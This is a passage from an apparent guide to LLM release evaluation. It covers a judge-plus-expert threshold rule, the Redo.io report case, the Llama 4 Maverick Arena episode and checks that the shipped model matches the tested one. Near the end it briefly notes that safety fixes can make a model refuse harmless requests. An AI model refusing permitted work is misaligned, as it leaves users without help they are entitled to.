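Both an LLM judge and human experts score each output from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of quality. The system passes only if

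J̄ ≥ δ_J and H̄ ≥ δ_H, and J_d ≥ δ_J,d and H_d ≥ δ_H,d for every dimension d

J̄ and H̄ are the judge's and the experts' average scores over all dimensions, J_d and H_d are their scores on dimension d, and each δ is a threshold the team chooses. A high score from the judge can't make up for a low one from the experts, nor can a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. After each attempt, the team records its thresholds, scores, decision and reasons on a card, even if it releases nothing.

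Komarla and Szymanski report one use of the rule, at Redo.io, a nonprofit that helps lawyers bring claims under California's Racial Justice Act. Ordinary software calculates racial disparities in sentencing, then a language model writes a report explaining the figures. An attorney must review every report before filing it. The automated judge scored 30 reports 15 times each, and three experts scored them independently.

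| What the report should do | Judge's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the confidence interval of the odds ratio | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Explain the confidence interval of the relative risk | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Take account of sample size (the same scores for three separate statistics) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Interpret p-values correctly | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Compare the statistical methods | 0.74 | 0.76 |
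| State the limits of the data | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Attribute disparities to systemic causes | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average of all nine dimensions | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Both averages look good and had risen since the previous version, the judge's by 0.21 and the experts' by 0.10. The team still decided against release. It had set no floors in advance, but Komarla and Szymanski point out that the system would have failed a floor of 0.80 on two dimensions, comparing methods and stating limits.

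The result depends on the floor, so a team that chose its floor after seeing this table could justify either releasing the system or holding it back. The system passes on every dimension with a floor of 0.70 but fails on five of the nine with a floor of 0.85, because the experts' scores on the three sample-size dimensions are then too low as well.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.08. The team blamed unclear scoring criteria and did not treat the human scores as reliable. Nearly identical scores on several dimensions may have lowered alpha, as they can lower kappa. But the experts' scores for how well the reports compared methods varied widely, so some of the disagreement was real.

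The framework is weak here because it lets a team ignore the human conditions when the experts agree too little. Release would then depend on the judge alone, even though nobody would know whether the judge was right. It would be safer to clarify the criteria and repeat the ratings.

The judge and the experts each score nine dimensions and an average, so a system has to meet 20 conditions. The floors need to allow for sampling error, or a good system may fail one by chance. Komarla and Szymanski let a team set a floor of zero for any dimension that doesn't need one.

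Developers using RLHF would also need to compare the candidate with the current release, because a candidate can meet every fixed minimum and still be worse than the model it replaces. The only published evidence so far is one decision not to release, which doesn't show whether the rule leads to better decisions than a team would make without it.

### Testing the version that ships

These results apply only to the version the team tested. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement called that version experimental, but the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. When they added the version Meta had released, it ranked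 32nd.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release. The paper criticised the site for letting some developers test many variants and publish only the best score. The site's operators disputed the paper's analysis and defended testing before release as a way to find the models that people like.

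Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants inflates its score even if the developer releases that exact variant. If 27 equally good variants each received 3,000 votes, the highest win rate would be expected to be about 1.8 percentage points too high, or 13 points on the Arena's scale. An error of this size is unlikely to explain a fall from second place to 32nd. The experimental version wrote longer answers and used many emoji, so voters were probably responding to a real difference between the models.

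Much smaller changes can also make a study's results outdated. In Meta's earlier study of Llama 2-Chat, removing ChatGPT's system prompt moved the win rate by eight points. Results could shift in the same way if, after collecting the ratings, a team changes the system prompt, compresses the model to run it more cheaply, or adds a safety filter. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6.2, as quoted by thezvi, the company found that the models had become easier to manipulate and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. A fix like this can increase refusals of harmless requests, so a team that makes one after its human study should at least repeat the tests for false refusals.

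The approval should therefore name the exact weights, system prompt, sampling settings and filters. Just before launch, the team can send 2,000 of the study's prompts through the finished product and have the judge compare the new responses with the saved ones, showing each pair in both orders. If nothing has changed, each set should win about half the time. At the prices given earlier, this check costs about $60, and it has an 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift in the judge's preference. An even result doesn't prove the versions are the same, because the judge may fail to detect a change or may rate both versions equally despite it. Someone should therefore also read a sample of the responses side by side.
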